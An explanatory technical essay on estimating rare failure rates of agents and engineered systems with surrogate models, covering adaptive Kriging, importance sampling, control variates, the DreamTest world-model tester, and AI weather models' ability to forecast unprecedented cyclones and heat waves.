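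Fitting a surrogate by squared error tends to shrink its outputs. Squaring penalizes large mistakes heavily, so when a surrogate can't predict whether a run will be extreme, it minimizes its expected error by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. These averages vary less than the outcomes themselves. Stretching the outputs by 5% would be less dangerous, because the surrogate would then overestimate the one-in-a-million rate by a factor of three.

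Suppose severity is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on factors recorded in the surrogate's data, such as speed and spacing, and one that depends on factors missing from them, such as tyre grip. If both parts follow bell curves and the recorded part accounts for about 90% of the variance, the prediction that minimises squared error is the recorded part alone, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The surrogate then predicts severities above 4.753 at a rate of 0.28 in a million, the same underestimate as before. This happens even though the fit is optimal, and many people would be happy with a model that explained 90% of the variance.

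Some surrogates, including many video generators, avoid this problem by drawing a random outcome from a predicted range, which can restore the missing spread. Their failure rate will be right if the spread is right, including the extreme values of any factor they can't observe, such as tyre grip. So the developer still has to know how often something rare happens, in this case extreme tyre grip rather than a crash.

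Specialists in uncertainty quantification share the sceptic's worry. In *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021) write that surrogates are "typically poorly suited to the task of rare event estimation" because they usually fail to capture the tail of the distribution. They cite Li and Xiu and a 2017 paper by Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox, and acknowledge that researchers are trying to build surrogates better suited to the task. They themselves studied particles carried by water through rock, and how the chance of an unusually slow crossing depends on assumptions about the rock. They solved the flow equations about 5,000 times for each estimate of that chance, and made a thousand such estimates under different assumptions. They did not save time by replacing the flow model with a surrogate. They fitted a surrogate only afterwards,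 to the estimated probabilities, which change smoothly as the assumptions change.

### Training the surrogate near the boundary

Defenders of surrogates have a good reply to the first premise, which is that a surrogate doesn't have to be fitted by its average error. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, point out that the failure probability depends only on the sign of the score. If a car misses a pedestrian by 20 metres and the surrogate predicts 12, it still correctly predicts no collision. Only errors that change the sign matter, and a reasonably good surrogate will make most of those close to the failure boundary.

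In the bell-curve example, a surrogate could predict 0 whenever X is below 4 and the true value of X otherwise. It would explain almost none of the variance and fail any ordinary accuracy test, but it would give exactly the right failure probability. So average error, whether high or low, doesn't reliably indicate whether a surrogate gets the failure probability right.

The best-known way to act on this is AK-MCS, a method that Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011. It combines Kriging (the curve-fitting method that attaches an error estimate to each prediction) with plain random sampling, and it works like this:

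1. The tester draws a large pool of conditions from the operating distribution, perhaps a million, without running any of them.
2. The tester runs the original simulator on a small starting set, often a dozen or so, and fits the Kriging model to the scores.
3. For every set of conditions in the pool, the model predicts a score μ with a standard deviation σ. The tester computes U = |μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the boundary.
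4. The tester runs the original simulator on the conditions with the smallest U, where the model is least sure of the sign, and refits the model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. When U exceeds 2 everywhere in the pool, the model puts the chance of a wrong sign at no more than about 2.3% for any of them. The tester stops and counts the predicted failures.

The original runs are concentrated on cases where the verdict is in doubt. Echard and colleagues report that the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately, and with fewer original runs, than the other surrogates they tried. The basic method works poorly for very rare failures. If failures occur once in a million cases, a random pool of a million cases contains only one on average. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the random pool with a better-targeted one to estimate failure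 rates between about one in a million and one in a billion.

Another way to get accuracy near the boundary is to use the original model for tests that the surrogate places close to it, as Li and Xiu do. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) build on that idea in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*. They agree with the sceptic that a single surrogate for the whole range of conditions captures the overall trend but is less accurate near the boundary, so they fit additional surrogates there.

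Solid evidence shows that these methods work on the problems they were designed for. Moustapha and colleagues tried 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, selection rule and stopping rule on 20 problems, with 2 to 100 inputs and failure rates from 3% down to about 1.3 in ten million. Each combination could add at most 100 runs of the original model, plus ten per input. At the lowest failure rate, plain random testing would need about 76 million runs to produce ten failures on average. When a combination failed badly, the surrogate was never the main cause. The team also ran the sampling methods on the original models without a surrogate, and some of them still failed on the hardest problems.

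The benchmark's accuracy figures are errors in the reliability index, which is the failure threshold on a bell-curve scale (4.753 for a one-in-a-million failure). For most problems the median error was below 1%. At one in a million, that puts the estimated failure probability within roughly a quarter of the true value, which is excellent for a few hundred runs. However, when the team ranked the combinations by speed, it accepted errors of up to 5%. By the arithmetic above, a 5% error in the index can make a one-in-a-million failure look more than three times rarer than it is.

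### How training near the boundary can still miss failures

The method must find the boundary before concentrating on it, and the boundary may have several separate parts. In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) examined 1,660 runs of adaptive Kriging on test problems with four known failure modes each. He counted a mode as learned if its estimated probability was between half and twice the true value. In 198 runs at least one mode was not learned, and in all 198 the estimated total failure probability was too low because errors in the other modes did not offset the lost probability.

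Most of those runs used up their budget without passing the stopping test, which would have warned a careful tester. But 17 of them passed, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value. They made up about 3.5% of the 487 runs that passed. The failures weren't even very rare, since the systems failed two to five times in a thousand.

The stopping test in these runs compares the expected number of wrong verdicts in the pool, calculated from the model's own error estimates, with the number of failures the model predicts. If the model confidently rates a whole failure region as safe, that region adds almost nothing to the expected number of wrong verdicts, and the test passes. Better error estimates may help. *AK-MCS-C2*, by Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, adds conformal prediction, a technique that sets error margins from the model's past mistakes without assuming that they follow a bell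 curve. But guarantees of this kind ordinarily hold on average over the conditions tested, so the margins could still be wrong in a small failure region that no run has visited.

Yeh also found that a method can underestimate the failure rate if it concentrates its runs too narrowly. One of his test problems was a steel truss with ten random inputs and a failure rate of about 1.5 in a thousand. Some versions of the method favoured likely conditions when searching for the most informative next run, and they placed nearly all their runs around the most likely way for the truss to fail. In the worst version, the median estimate after 200 runs was 31% of the true failure rate, because the surrogate classified failures elsewhere along the boundary as safe. Ordinary AK-MCS spread its runs more widely and typically came within about 1% of the true rate.

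### Why agents are a harder case

Adaptive Kriging works best when a test has few inputs, a smooth score, and a boundary the tester can find. The runway study by Moss and colleagues was close to ideal in one respect, because each test had only two settings and the detector processed a single image. An agent acting over a long episode is much further from these conditions.

The number of inputs grows with the length of the episode. If two things can vary at random at each step, such as a pedestrian's movement and the noise in a sensor, an episode of 500 steps has 1,000 inputs. Moustapha and colleagues found that ordinary Kriging did noticeably worse on problems with 20 or more inputs, though some other surrogates held up better. They left out problems with hundreds of inputs, as well as dynamic and time-dependent problems, because these need special treatment. A quadratic surrogate has 6 coefficients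 for 2 inputs, 5,151 for 100 inputs and 501,501 for 1,000. Unless most of the coefficients are close to zero, the tester needs at least one run for each. At 30 seconds a run, 501,501 runs would take about 174 days, not counting any effort to find the boundary.

A tester can cut the number of inputs by describing each episode with a few settings, such as the fog density and the pedestrian's starting point, and treating everything else as chance. But then no sharp boundary separates safe settings from failing ones, so the surrogate has to learn the probability of failure for each combination of settings instead of classifying it as safe or failing. If that probability is one in 5,000, a single run of the combination will nearly always end safely.

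The score that a surrogate predicts may also not be smooth. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) warns that most surrogate methods need a continuous, smooth score, and that many break down completely when the score jumps or when the only result is pass or fail. Agents often produce such jumps. A gripper that closes a millimetre further left may miss the handle, after which the robot behaves quite differently for the rest of the episode. A language-model agent may send an email or not send it, with no obvious measure of how close it came to sending it.

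Their own method uses only pass or fail results. It divides the space of conditions into cells with a completed run at each corner, and treats a cell as safe if all its corners are safe. They recommend it for at most eight inputs and caution that it can miss a small pocket of failures entirely inside a cell it treats as safe. A rare failure that needs a combination of several conditions could easily form such a pocket.

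World models are also harder to focus on failures, because developers want to use one world model for many agents, and each agent has its own failure boundary. AK-MCS fits an outcome surrogate to a single system, so it can concentrate its runs near that system's boundary. One version of a car may fail when a cyclist swerves at close range, while the next handles the swerve but fails when braking on wet leaves. A developer could train the world model more heavily on situations near the current agent's failures, but would have to search the original environment for new ones whenever the agent changed.

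## The case for letting the surrogate choose tests and the original judge them

A tester who only wants to find failures needs little more than a surrogate to choose tests and the original environment to show whether the agent fails them. Estimating how often failures occur takes more care, because the tester must also account for the tests that were never run in the original. Engineers have three main ways to do this.

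### Rerunning the doubtful cases

Li and Xiu followed their counterexamples with a remedy, which they call a hybrid approach:

1. Fit a surrogate ĝ to the limit state function g, and choose a margin γ.
2. Draw many sets of conditions from the operating distribution, perhaps a million, and compute ĝ for all of them.
3. Count every run with ĝ below −γ as a failure and every run with ĝ above γ as safe.
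4. Run the original on the rest, and count those with g below zero as failures.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of conditions drawn.

With γ at zero, the tester relies on the surrogate alone. With a huge γ, the method becomes plain Monte Carlo testing in the original. To find out how large γ has to be, Li and Xiu measure the surrogate's error as

eₖ = (E|g − ĝ|ᵏ)^(1/k)

for any k of at least 1, so that e₂ is the root mean square error. They prove that the estimated failure probability is within ε of the true one whenever

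γ > eₖ / ε^(1/k)

The hybrid can misjudge a run only if ĝ lies beyond the margin on one side of zero while g lies on the other side, so the surrogate must be off by more than γ. By the inequality in the previous section, extended here to any k, the share of such runs is at most (eₖ/γ)ᵏ, and the condition on γ makes this smaller than ε. The surrogate doesn't have to be especially accurate, but a less accurate one needs a wider margin and therefore more runs of the original.

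The number of original runs becomes a problem when failures are rare. For a failure rate of one in a million, a tester might want ε to be one in ten million, which is an error of 10%. With k = 2, the margin must then be about 3,160 times the root mean square error. Suppose the score is the gap between a car and a pedestrian, and the surrogate's root mean square error is 5 centimetres. The margin is then 158 metres, so the tester would have to run the original for almost every pedestrian encounter. A larger k reduces the multiplier (it is 56 for k = 4), but eₖ then gives more weight to the largest errors, and as k grows, the margin approaches the surrogate's worst error.

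The theorem's margin assumes no knowledge of where the surrogate's errors are, and the margin actually needed can be far smaller. For example, the surrogate from the previous section that shrinks every severity by 5% misses 72% of the one-in-a-million failures. The theorem calls for a margin of 158 standard deviations, which would include every run. But a margin of 0.24 would catch all the missed failures, and only about one run in a million would fall inside it. A tester who somehow knew this could draw ten million sets of conditions, run the original on about nine of them, and get the same answer as from running it on all ten million.

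Li and Xiu acknowledge that a tester rarely knows the surrogate's error, so they also offer a version that doesn't need it. The tester sorts the conditions by how close ĝ is to zero, runs the original on the nearest 100, corrects any wrong verdicts, and continues with the next 100 until a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. They tried this on a simple decay equation with a failure probability of 0.0036, using a million draws. When the surrogate was a polynomial of degree 11, 300 original runs gave exactly the same estimate as running the original on all million draws. When it was a straight line, the method stopped after 428,900 original runs with an estimate that was off by 0.0057, more than the failure probability itself. It stopped because one batch of 100 happened to contain no wrong verdicts, although at least 5,700 remained further down the list. A rare failure that the surrogate rates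 as safe by a wide margin would be near the end of that list, and the method would stop before reaching it.

### Oversampling suspected failures and weighting the results

Importance sampling leaves every verdict to the original. The tester draws N tests from a proposal distribution q that favours suspected failures, runs the original on all of them, and calculates

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{xᵢ fails in the original} × π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

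Here π(x) is how likely the conditions x are in real operation, and q(x) is how likely the tester is to draw them. The test's weight is π(x)/q(x). Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in a million, and the tester stages this in one test out of ten. Each such test has a weight of 0.00001. If the tester runs 1,000 tests, about 100 will include the child. If the car fails in 20 of those and in no others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one failure in five million trips.

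The tester uses the surrogate to construct q. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe the usual method, multifidelity importance sampling. The tester runs it on a very large sample of ordinary conditions, keeps those where the surrogate predicts a failure, and fits a smooth distribution q to them, typically a mixture of several bell curves. The tester then draws new tests from q and runs them in the original.

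The ideal proposal would be

q*(x) = 1{x fails in the original} × π(x) / P(fail)

Every test drawn from q* fails, and every weight equals P(fail), so a single run would give the exact answer, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Constructing q* requires knowing the failure region and its probability, but a surrogate can approximate q*. The closer the surrogate's failure region is to the real one, the fewer original runs the tester needs.

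The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, meaning it is right on average over many repeated test campaigns. This holds as long as q(x) is above zero wherever π(x) is, as Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) explain in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. Strictly, this is only necessary for the conditions that can cause a failure. The surrogate's errors then affect only how many runs the tester needs for a given precision.

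But an unbiased estimate can still be wrong in most campaigns. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and half of the failures come from a region where every test fails, but q selects a test from that region only once in 10,000 tests. About nine out of ten campaigns of 1,000 tests never enter the region and give an estimate of roughly half the true rate. Most of the others enter it once and give an estimate of about 5.5 times the true rate. The average over all campaigns is correct, but a developer runs only one campaign and cannot tell from its results whether the estimate is too low or too high.

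A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests from ordinary operation. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships, energy systems and other equipment, explains this "defensive mixture" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, using a method from a 2026 paper by Dietrich and colleagues. A share α of the tests comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from π. The condition for an unbiased estimate then always holds, and no weight can exceed 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α is one half. This limit prevents a single unlikely failure from dominating the estimate. The mixture does little to find a failure region that the surrogate never suggested, because the ordinary tests find such a region no faster than random testing would.

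DNV reports results for a cruise control that has to brake behind another car and a drone that has to stay within a range of heights. In each case, a Gaussian process located the likely failure region and a more realistic simulator judged the tests. Estimates of the failure probability varied less than with random testing, and the upper limits on it were tighter. The drone was harder to test because it has more variables, and its testers had to avoid relying too heavily on an imperfect surrogate.

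### Correcting the surrogate's estimate

A tester can also start from the surrogate's own failure rate and use original runs to correct it, because

P(fail) = P(surrogate predicts failure) + [P(fail) − P(surrogate predicts failure)]

The tester can estimate the first term very precisely by running the surrogate millions of times. The term in brackets is the correction, and estimating it requires pass-or-fail results from both the surrogate and the original on the same runs. Each failure the surrogate misses adds 1 to the sum, each false alarm subtracts 1, and agreement adds nothing. For the surrogate that shrinks severities by 5%, the first term is 0.28 in a million and the correction is 0.72 in a million.

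With randomly chosen tests, the original would have to run over a million times to find one of those missed failures. Renganathan and Booth therefore combine the correction with importance sampling. They fit a Gaussian process to the original's results so far, use it to draw a new batch of tests from likely failure regions, run the original on those, and refit. Part of each batch comes from ordinary conditions, starting at about 30% and shrinking slowly enough that, with unlimited runs, the tests would eventually cover the whole space.

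Renganathan and Booth prove that the correction makes the estimate less variable only if the surrogate's verdicts and the corrections are not too strongly negatively correlated. When failures are rare, the weights are equal and the surrogate takes almost no computation, this means that at least half of the failures the surrogate predicts must be real. If more than half are false alarms, the tester would get a less variable estimate by ignoring the surrogate's verdicts.

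Chaudhuri and Willcox describe a more flexible version, the control variate, which multiplies the surrogate's contribution by a coefficient that the tester can lower when the surrogate is poor. They also point out that for a failure probability, the surrogate's pass-or-fail results must correlate with the original's on the same tests, and that correlated raw outputs aren't enough. A world model whose success rates track real ones across eight robot policies may therefore be no use for correcting the failure rate of any one policy.

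Renganathan and Booth tested their method on two artificial functions and two engineering problems, repeating each test ten times. One artificial function had four separate failure regions and, in its harder version, a failure rate of about nine in 100,000. In an easier version, five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method found all four after 45 original runs. The rarest failure was a steel shaft twisting or yielding under load, which had a probability of 4.7 in a million. The method's estimate was close to that figure after fewer than 100 original runs. Random testing would need about two million runs to produce ten such failures.

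However, the method calculates its correction from the same original runs it uses to train the surrogate. A Gaussian process of the kind the paper describes passes exactly through its training points, so on those runs its verdicts match the original's and the correction is zero. The good results must then come mostly from an accurate surrogate, which is easier to achieve on smooth problems with two to five inputs. To reveal the surrogate's mistakes, the correction has to use original runs that were kept out of the training data.

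### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Tests of agents seldom produce the smooth scores that these methods use. When Uesato and colleagues tested a humanoid agent in 2018, each episode showed only whether it fell, and the fully trained agent fell too rarely for a model to learn from its falls.

They trained the model on earlier versions of the same agent instead. An agent fails often while it is learning, and the training process has already recorded those failures. Their failure predictor is a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions x and a description θ of the agent's version, such as its training step. To see why this could work, suppose the probability is a product, g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the conditions are and h measures how fragile the agent is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the network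 can learn g about 1,000 times faster from it. Its estimate of h for the final agent may be badly wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the order of the tests doesn't change.

To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. For the typical humanoid agent, this took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search was 61 times faster than random testing, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

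Estimating the failure rate required a different way of choosing tests. Uesato and colleagues show that when a test's outcome is partly random, it is best to choose conditions x with probability proportional to √f(x) × π(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure under those conditions and π(x) is their probability in ordinary use. The square root gives conditions with a small chance of failure a larger share of the runs than f itself would. The tester draws ordinary conditions and accepts each with probability √f(x), so the method needs a supply of realistic conditions but no formula for how likely each one is. That would be useful for language-model agents, because nobody can write down the probability of a particular request, but a developer may have millions of logged requests to draw from.

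The humanoid's testers needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to be 95% sure that their estimate of the failure rate was within a factor of three. This is a 34-fold saving, compared with roughly 3,000-fold for finding a single fall. The saving was smaller because the predictor had to give reasonable scores to all the conditions that could cause a fall, rather than just rank some of them near the top. If it underestimates the risk of some conditions, the tester will often underestimate the failure rate too, as Uesato and colleagues warn.

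The approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler method makes an even stronger assumption, because it reruns the final agent only on the exact conditions in which earlier versions failed. This often worked well, but for one of five humanoid agents it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle all of those conditions while still failing in others.

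### DreamTest: imagining the episode before running it

Later tools also used surrogates to choose tests. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two that it uses for comparison, SAMOTA and INDAGO. SAMOTA guides tests of driving systems with conventional outcome surrogates, including kriging and polynomials. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a small neural network on the settings and the pass-or-fail results recorded while an agent was learning. It then searches for settings with a high predicted chance of failure, often by making small changes to recorded failures.

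Both tools go straight from a test's settings to its result and ignore what happened during the episode. DreamTest uses those discarded records to train a world model. For each test, the model takes the settings and predicts, step by step, what the agent will do, what it will observe next, whether the episode will end, and whether the ending is a failure. The tester repeats this several times for the same settings, with random variation, and averages the results:

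s(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ P(rollout k ends at step t) × (predicted failure score at step t)

The world model includes an imitation of the agent, learned from its past actions, so the tester can score thousands of tests without running the real agent or the simulator. Xu and colleagues then run the real agent in the original simulator on the 50 most promising tests.

This approach was tried on three agents. The Parking agent drives a car to a free space and fails if it hits another vehicle or doesn't park. The Humanoid agent has to stay upright for 300 steps, starting from a slightly disturbed pose. The DonkeyCar agent steers around a generated track using camera images and fails if it leaves the road. Each test has 24 settings for Parking, 47 for Humanoid and 24 for DonkeyCar.

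The team also reran most of the logged tests with the finished agents, since a result from early in training may no longer hold. More than half of the recorded Parking failures now passed. Changes from pass to fail matter more to a tester who relies on the log. By the published counts, about 30% of the finished Parking agent's failures had been logged as passes, as had 44% of DonkeyCar's and nearly 60% of Humanoid's. Some of these changes are due to chance, because each test ran only once. Even so, an agent's training log is a rough guide to its present failures.

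The table's prediction scores come from these updated results. Average precision measures how well a surrogate ranks failing tests above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the failure rate. The last three columns show how many new failures each approach confirmed in 50 runs of the original simulator, averaged over ten repetitions. For DreamTest and its rivals, these columns show results for the best combination of surrogate and search method, with ten copies of the surrogate averaged together.

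| Task | Failure rate | Average precision: DreamTest | Average precision: best rival | New failures: DreamTest | New failures: best rival | New failures: random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 at most |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Fewer than 1 |

Choosing tests with a surrogate clearly beats choosing them at random. On Parking, the best search found 29 times as many failures as random testing. Random testing would need about 1,450 runs to find the same number, or 12 hours at 30 seconds a run. Training ten world models one after another takes a little over three hours, and the search takes another 30 to 60 minutes. The surrogate would save much more time with an agent that fails less often, if it could still predict that agent's failures.

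The evidence that DreamTest beats other surrogates is more mixed. Its lead in new failures was statistically significant on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid (p = 0.10). On Humanoid, its average precision was also not significantly better than that of two simpler surrogates, one of them a polynomial. The search method mattered at least as much as the choice of surrogate. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest found 12.2 new failures when the tester ranked 3,000 fresh tracks, but 3.8 with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines promising tests. The genetic algorithm started from recorded failures, and 33 of its 50 runs repeated them exactly.

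Xu and colleagues leave such repeats out of their counts. They treat a failure as new if its settings, rounded to four decimal places, don't match those of any recorded failure. This is generous, because moving a parked car by a millimetre could turn an old failure into a new one. To check for variety, they grouped the failures by how the episodes unfolded, varying the number of groups from 2 to 40. When the tester ranked fresh tests, DreamTest covered the most groups on Parking and Humanoid for almost every number of groups, but on DonkeyCar some simpler surrogates did better when there were few groups. Failures in different groups can still have the same cause, so the number of distinct faults remains unknown.

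A further check used five sets of tests that differed from the training data, including parking spaces the agent had never been sent to, more extreme starting positions, and tracks with sharper curves. DreamTest had the highest average precision on all five, and its lead was significant in 23 of 25 comparisons with other surrogates. The largest gain was for cars starting from unfamiliar positions (0.20, against 0.08 for the next-best surrogate). The smallest absolute gain was for unfamiliar parking spaces (0.07 against 0.06). There, the difference was not significant, and DreamTest distinguished failures from passes only slightly better than chance.

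### A poor estimator can be a good finder

The Parking model's average precision of 0.12 would be far too low for a surrogate meant to replace the simulator. Most of the tests it ranks highly are safe, and many failures are far down its list. The surrogates' imagined episodes are also inaccurate. After 30 steps on Humanoid and DonkeyCar, they are only about 8% to 9% closer to the real episodes than predicting the average episode every time. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the real car has left the road, which pushes the failure scores towards zero. A developer who read those scores as probabilities would conclude that the agent was safer than it is.

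The search still works despite this, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose 100,000 possible tests include 100 failures, and a surrogate ranks ten of them in its top 50 and scatters the other 90 at random. The surrogate would miss those 90 failures if it replaced the simulator, but running its top 50 tests in the simulator would find ten. Only about one in twenty random sets of 50 tests would contain a failure.

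The imagined episodes improve prediction on some tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted the result directly from the test's settings, average precision (measured here against the original log) fell from 0.39 to 0.18 on DonkeyCar and from 0.16 to 0.12 on Parking. It hardly changed on Humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls. So a rollout can drift far from reality and still show that a particular bend is dangerous for a particular driver.

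However, the 50 confirmed results can't be turned into a failure rate, because ranking and hill climbing pick the tests with the highest scores. Most other tests have no chance of selection, so the tester can't correct for the selection by weighting the results. A developer who wants both failures to fix and an estimate of how common they are has to run two campaigns, or choose tests at random with known probabilities, as Uesato and colleagues did. DreamTest's scores could serve as the acceptance probabilities in their method, with a minimum above zero so that every test has a chance. The scores would then affect how many runs the estimate needs but not its average value.

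It is also unclear how much of this applies to much rarer failures. The failure rates in these three tasks are between 1.4% and 12.8%, and even the Parking log contained 132 failures to learn from. The best evidence for agents that seldom fail still comes from the 2018 humanoid, and that result depended on earlier versions falling in similar ways.

Running the tests in the original also means that the failures happen there. This is harmless if the original is a simulator. On a physical robot, a method that raises the share of failing runs from 1% to 29% also breaks 29 times as many things per hour, so testers need dummies and props like those in the Gemini safety tests. For an agent that sends emails or deletes files, testers can use a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software, but the results are only as accurate as the copy.

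## Whether a surrogate can reproduce failures it has rarely or never seen

A surrogate can help find a failure only if it rates the failing test as risky, and it can replace the original environment only if it reproduces the failure. Both are hard when its training data contain few such failures or none. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on its data and on how well it generalises from them. How far it has to generalise depends on what the data lack:

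- They may lack a combination of familiar parts. A driving log might include dusk, parked vans and children on pavements, but no child stepping out from behind a van at dusk.
- They may lack a stronger version of a familiar event. The log might include gusts that nudge the car, but none that push it into the next lane.
- They may lack a whole mechanism. The log might include plenty of rain, but no case of tyres lifting off the road on a film of water, after which steering and brakes hardly work.

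There is no sharp boundary between these cases. Heavier rain affects a car as ordinary rain does, only more strongly, until water lifts the tyres off the road. A developer may not know in advance when that will happen.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

The cleanest test comes from weather forecasting. An AI weather model is a world model that takes the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts its state six hours later, and repeats this to forecast days ahead. Researchers have decades of training records, so they can remove one kind of event from them and check whether the model can still produce it.

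In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, NVIDIA's AI weather model, could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. The team used records from 1979 to 2015 and measured a cyclone's strength by its air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From one training set, they removed every sample in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones but kept weaker ones. This made the set a quarter smaller, so they also made a control set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five models on each of five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below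 970 hectopascals.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong cyclones | Barely below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Well below 970 for many storms there |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Well below 970 for many storms there |

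Hurricane Lee in 2023 was a typical case. When the training data included strong cyclones, almost all of the 255 forecasts reached Category 5. Without them, every forecast had the storm weakening at first and then staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. When the team started its forecasts from a storm that was already strong, the model weakened it towards the pressures in its training data. A few forecasts for other storms reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable. *WIND* (2026) describes a similar drift on a global scale, in which AI models that start from a warmer world return to the climate they were trained on.

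These are missed failures, and the usual accuracy scores did not reveal them. The model trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full model did.

Every training set for this model still contained similarly low pressures, from cyclones outside the tropics. But those cyclones form by a different mechanism, in which pressure and wind are related differently, and they did not help the model with tropical storms. A tester who checks only whether each variable stays within its training range could therefore trust a surrogate in conditions where it is unreliable.

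Examples from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong cyclones from one basin still predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, though they usually did worse than the full model. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full one. This surprised the team, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and the model could have treated strong cyclones as unique to the Atlantic.

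### Familiar events in unfamiliar places

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, distinguishes two ways a model can predict an unprecedented event. It can extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or "translocate" from equally strong events of the same type elsewhere. The test case was the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square, while the highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two of the three AI models tested predicted more than 50 mm, and the third predicted less than 33 mm.

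Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The wind and humidity were each within the range recorded around Dubai, and only their combination was new there. The team found evidence of translocation and none of extrapolation. Retraining these larger models from scratch would have been very expensive, so the team fine-tuned a model on altered data and traced which regions influenced its forecasts. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the cyclone experiment.

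According to *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026), an ocean emulator reproduced the large-scale climate of 6,000 years ago but did less well on processes deep in the ocean. That climate was another new combination that mostly shifted familiar patterns and did not require values far outside the training data.

These results support part of Waymo's case for building on a general video model. But the borrowed examples help only if they involve the same mechanism as the failure being tested, and a video of a different vehicle in a flood may not.

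Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report a more hopeful result for stronger events. Their model, StormGen, generates hourly rainfall maps for the area around Houston. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the model the start of each storm and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

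This contradicts the cyclone experiment less directly than it may seem to. The team withheld storms based on their combined duration and intensity, so some may have had peak intensities found in the training data but durations that were not. The team also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so the 34.4% doesn't measure how often such storms occur. Tsao and colleagues want generated storms counted as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

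Newer AI weather models have improved most at predicting where cyclones go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted location better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. The team did not withhold strong cyclones from training, so the study doesn't show whether these models could forecast strong cyclones without having trained on any.

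### Extremes at the wrong rate

Generating an extreme event is easier than generating it at the right rate. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) found that a climate emulator produced extremes beyond the range of its training data, but they say the emulator needs more investigation before anyone relies on it for statistics on such extremes.

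*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) compares how often extreme heat waves occur in an AI emulator and in the original environment. That environment was PlaSim, a physical climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times as a reference. The researchers trained the emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output and ran it 50,000 times too. For week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest, the emulator gave wrong frequencies even for events that recur every decade or so. A once-a-decade heat wave should occur about ten times in 100 years of training data, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

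The same emulator was very good at guiding PlaSim simulations. The team started 400 simulations in early July and paused them at set times. At each pause, the emulator forecast which ones were heading for a heat wave at the start of August. The algorithm copied the promising simulations, dropped some of the others, and tracked the probabilities to correct for this selection. With 400 simulations, this method accurately estimated the frequency of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while ordinary sampling was accurate only up to about once in 50 years.

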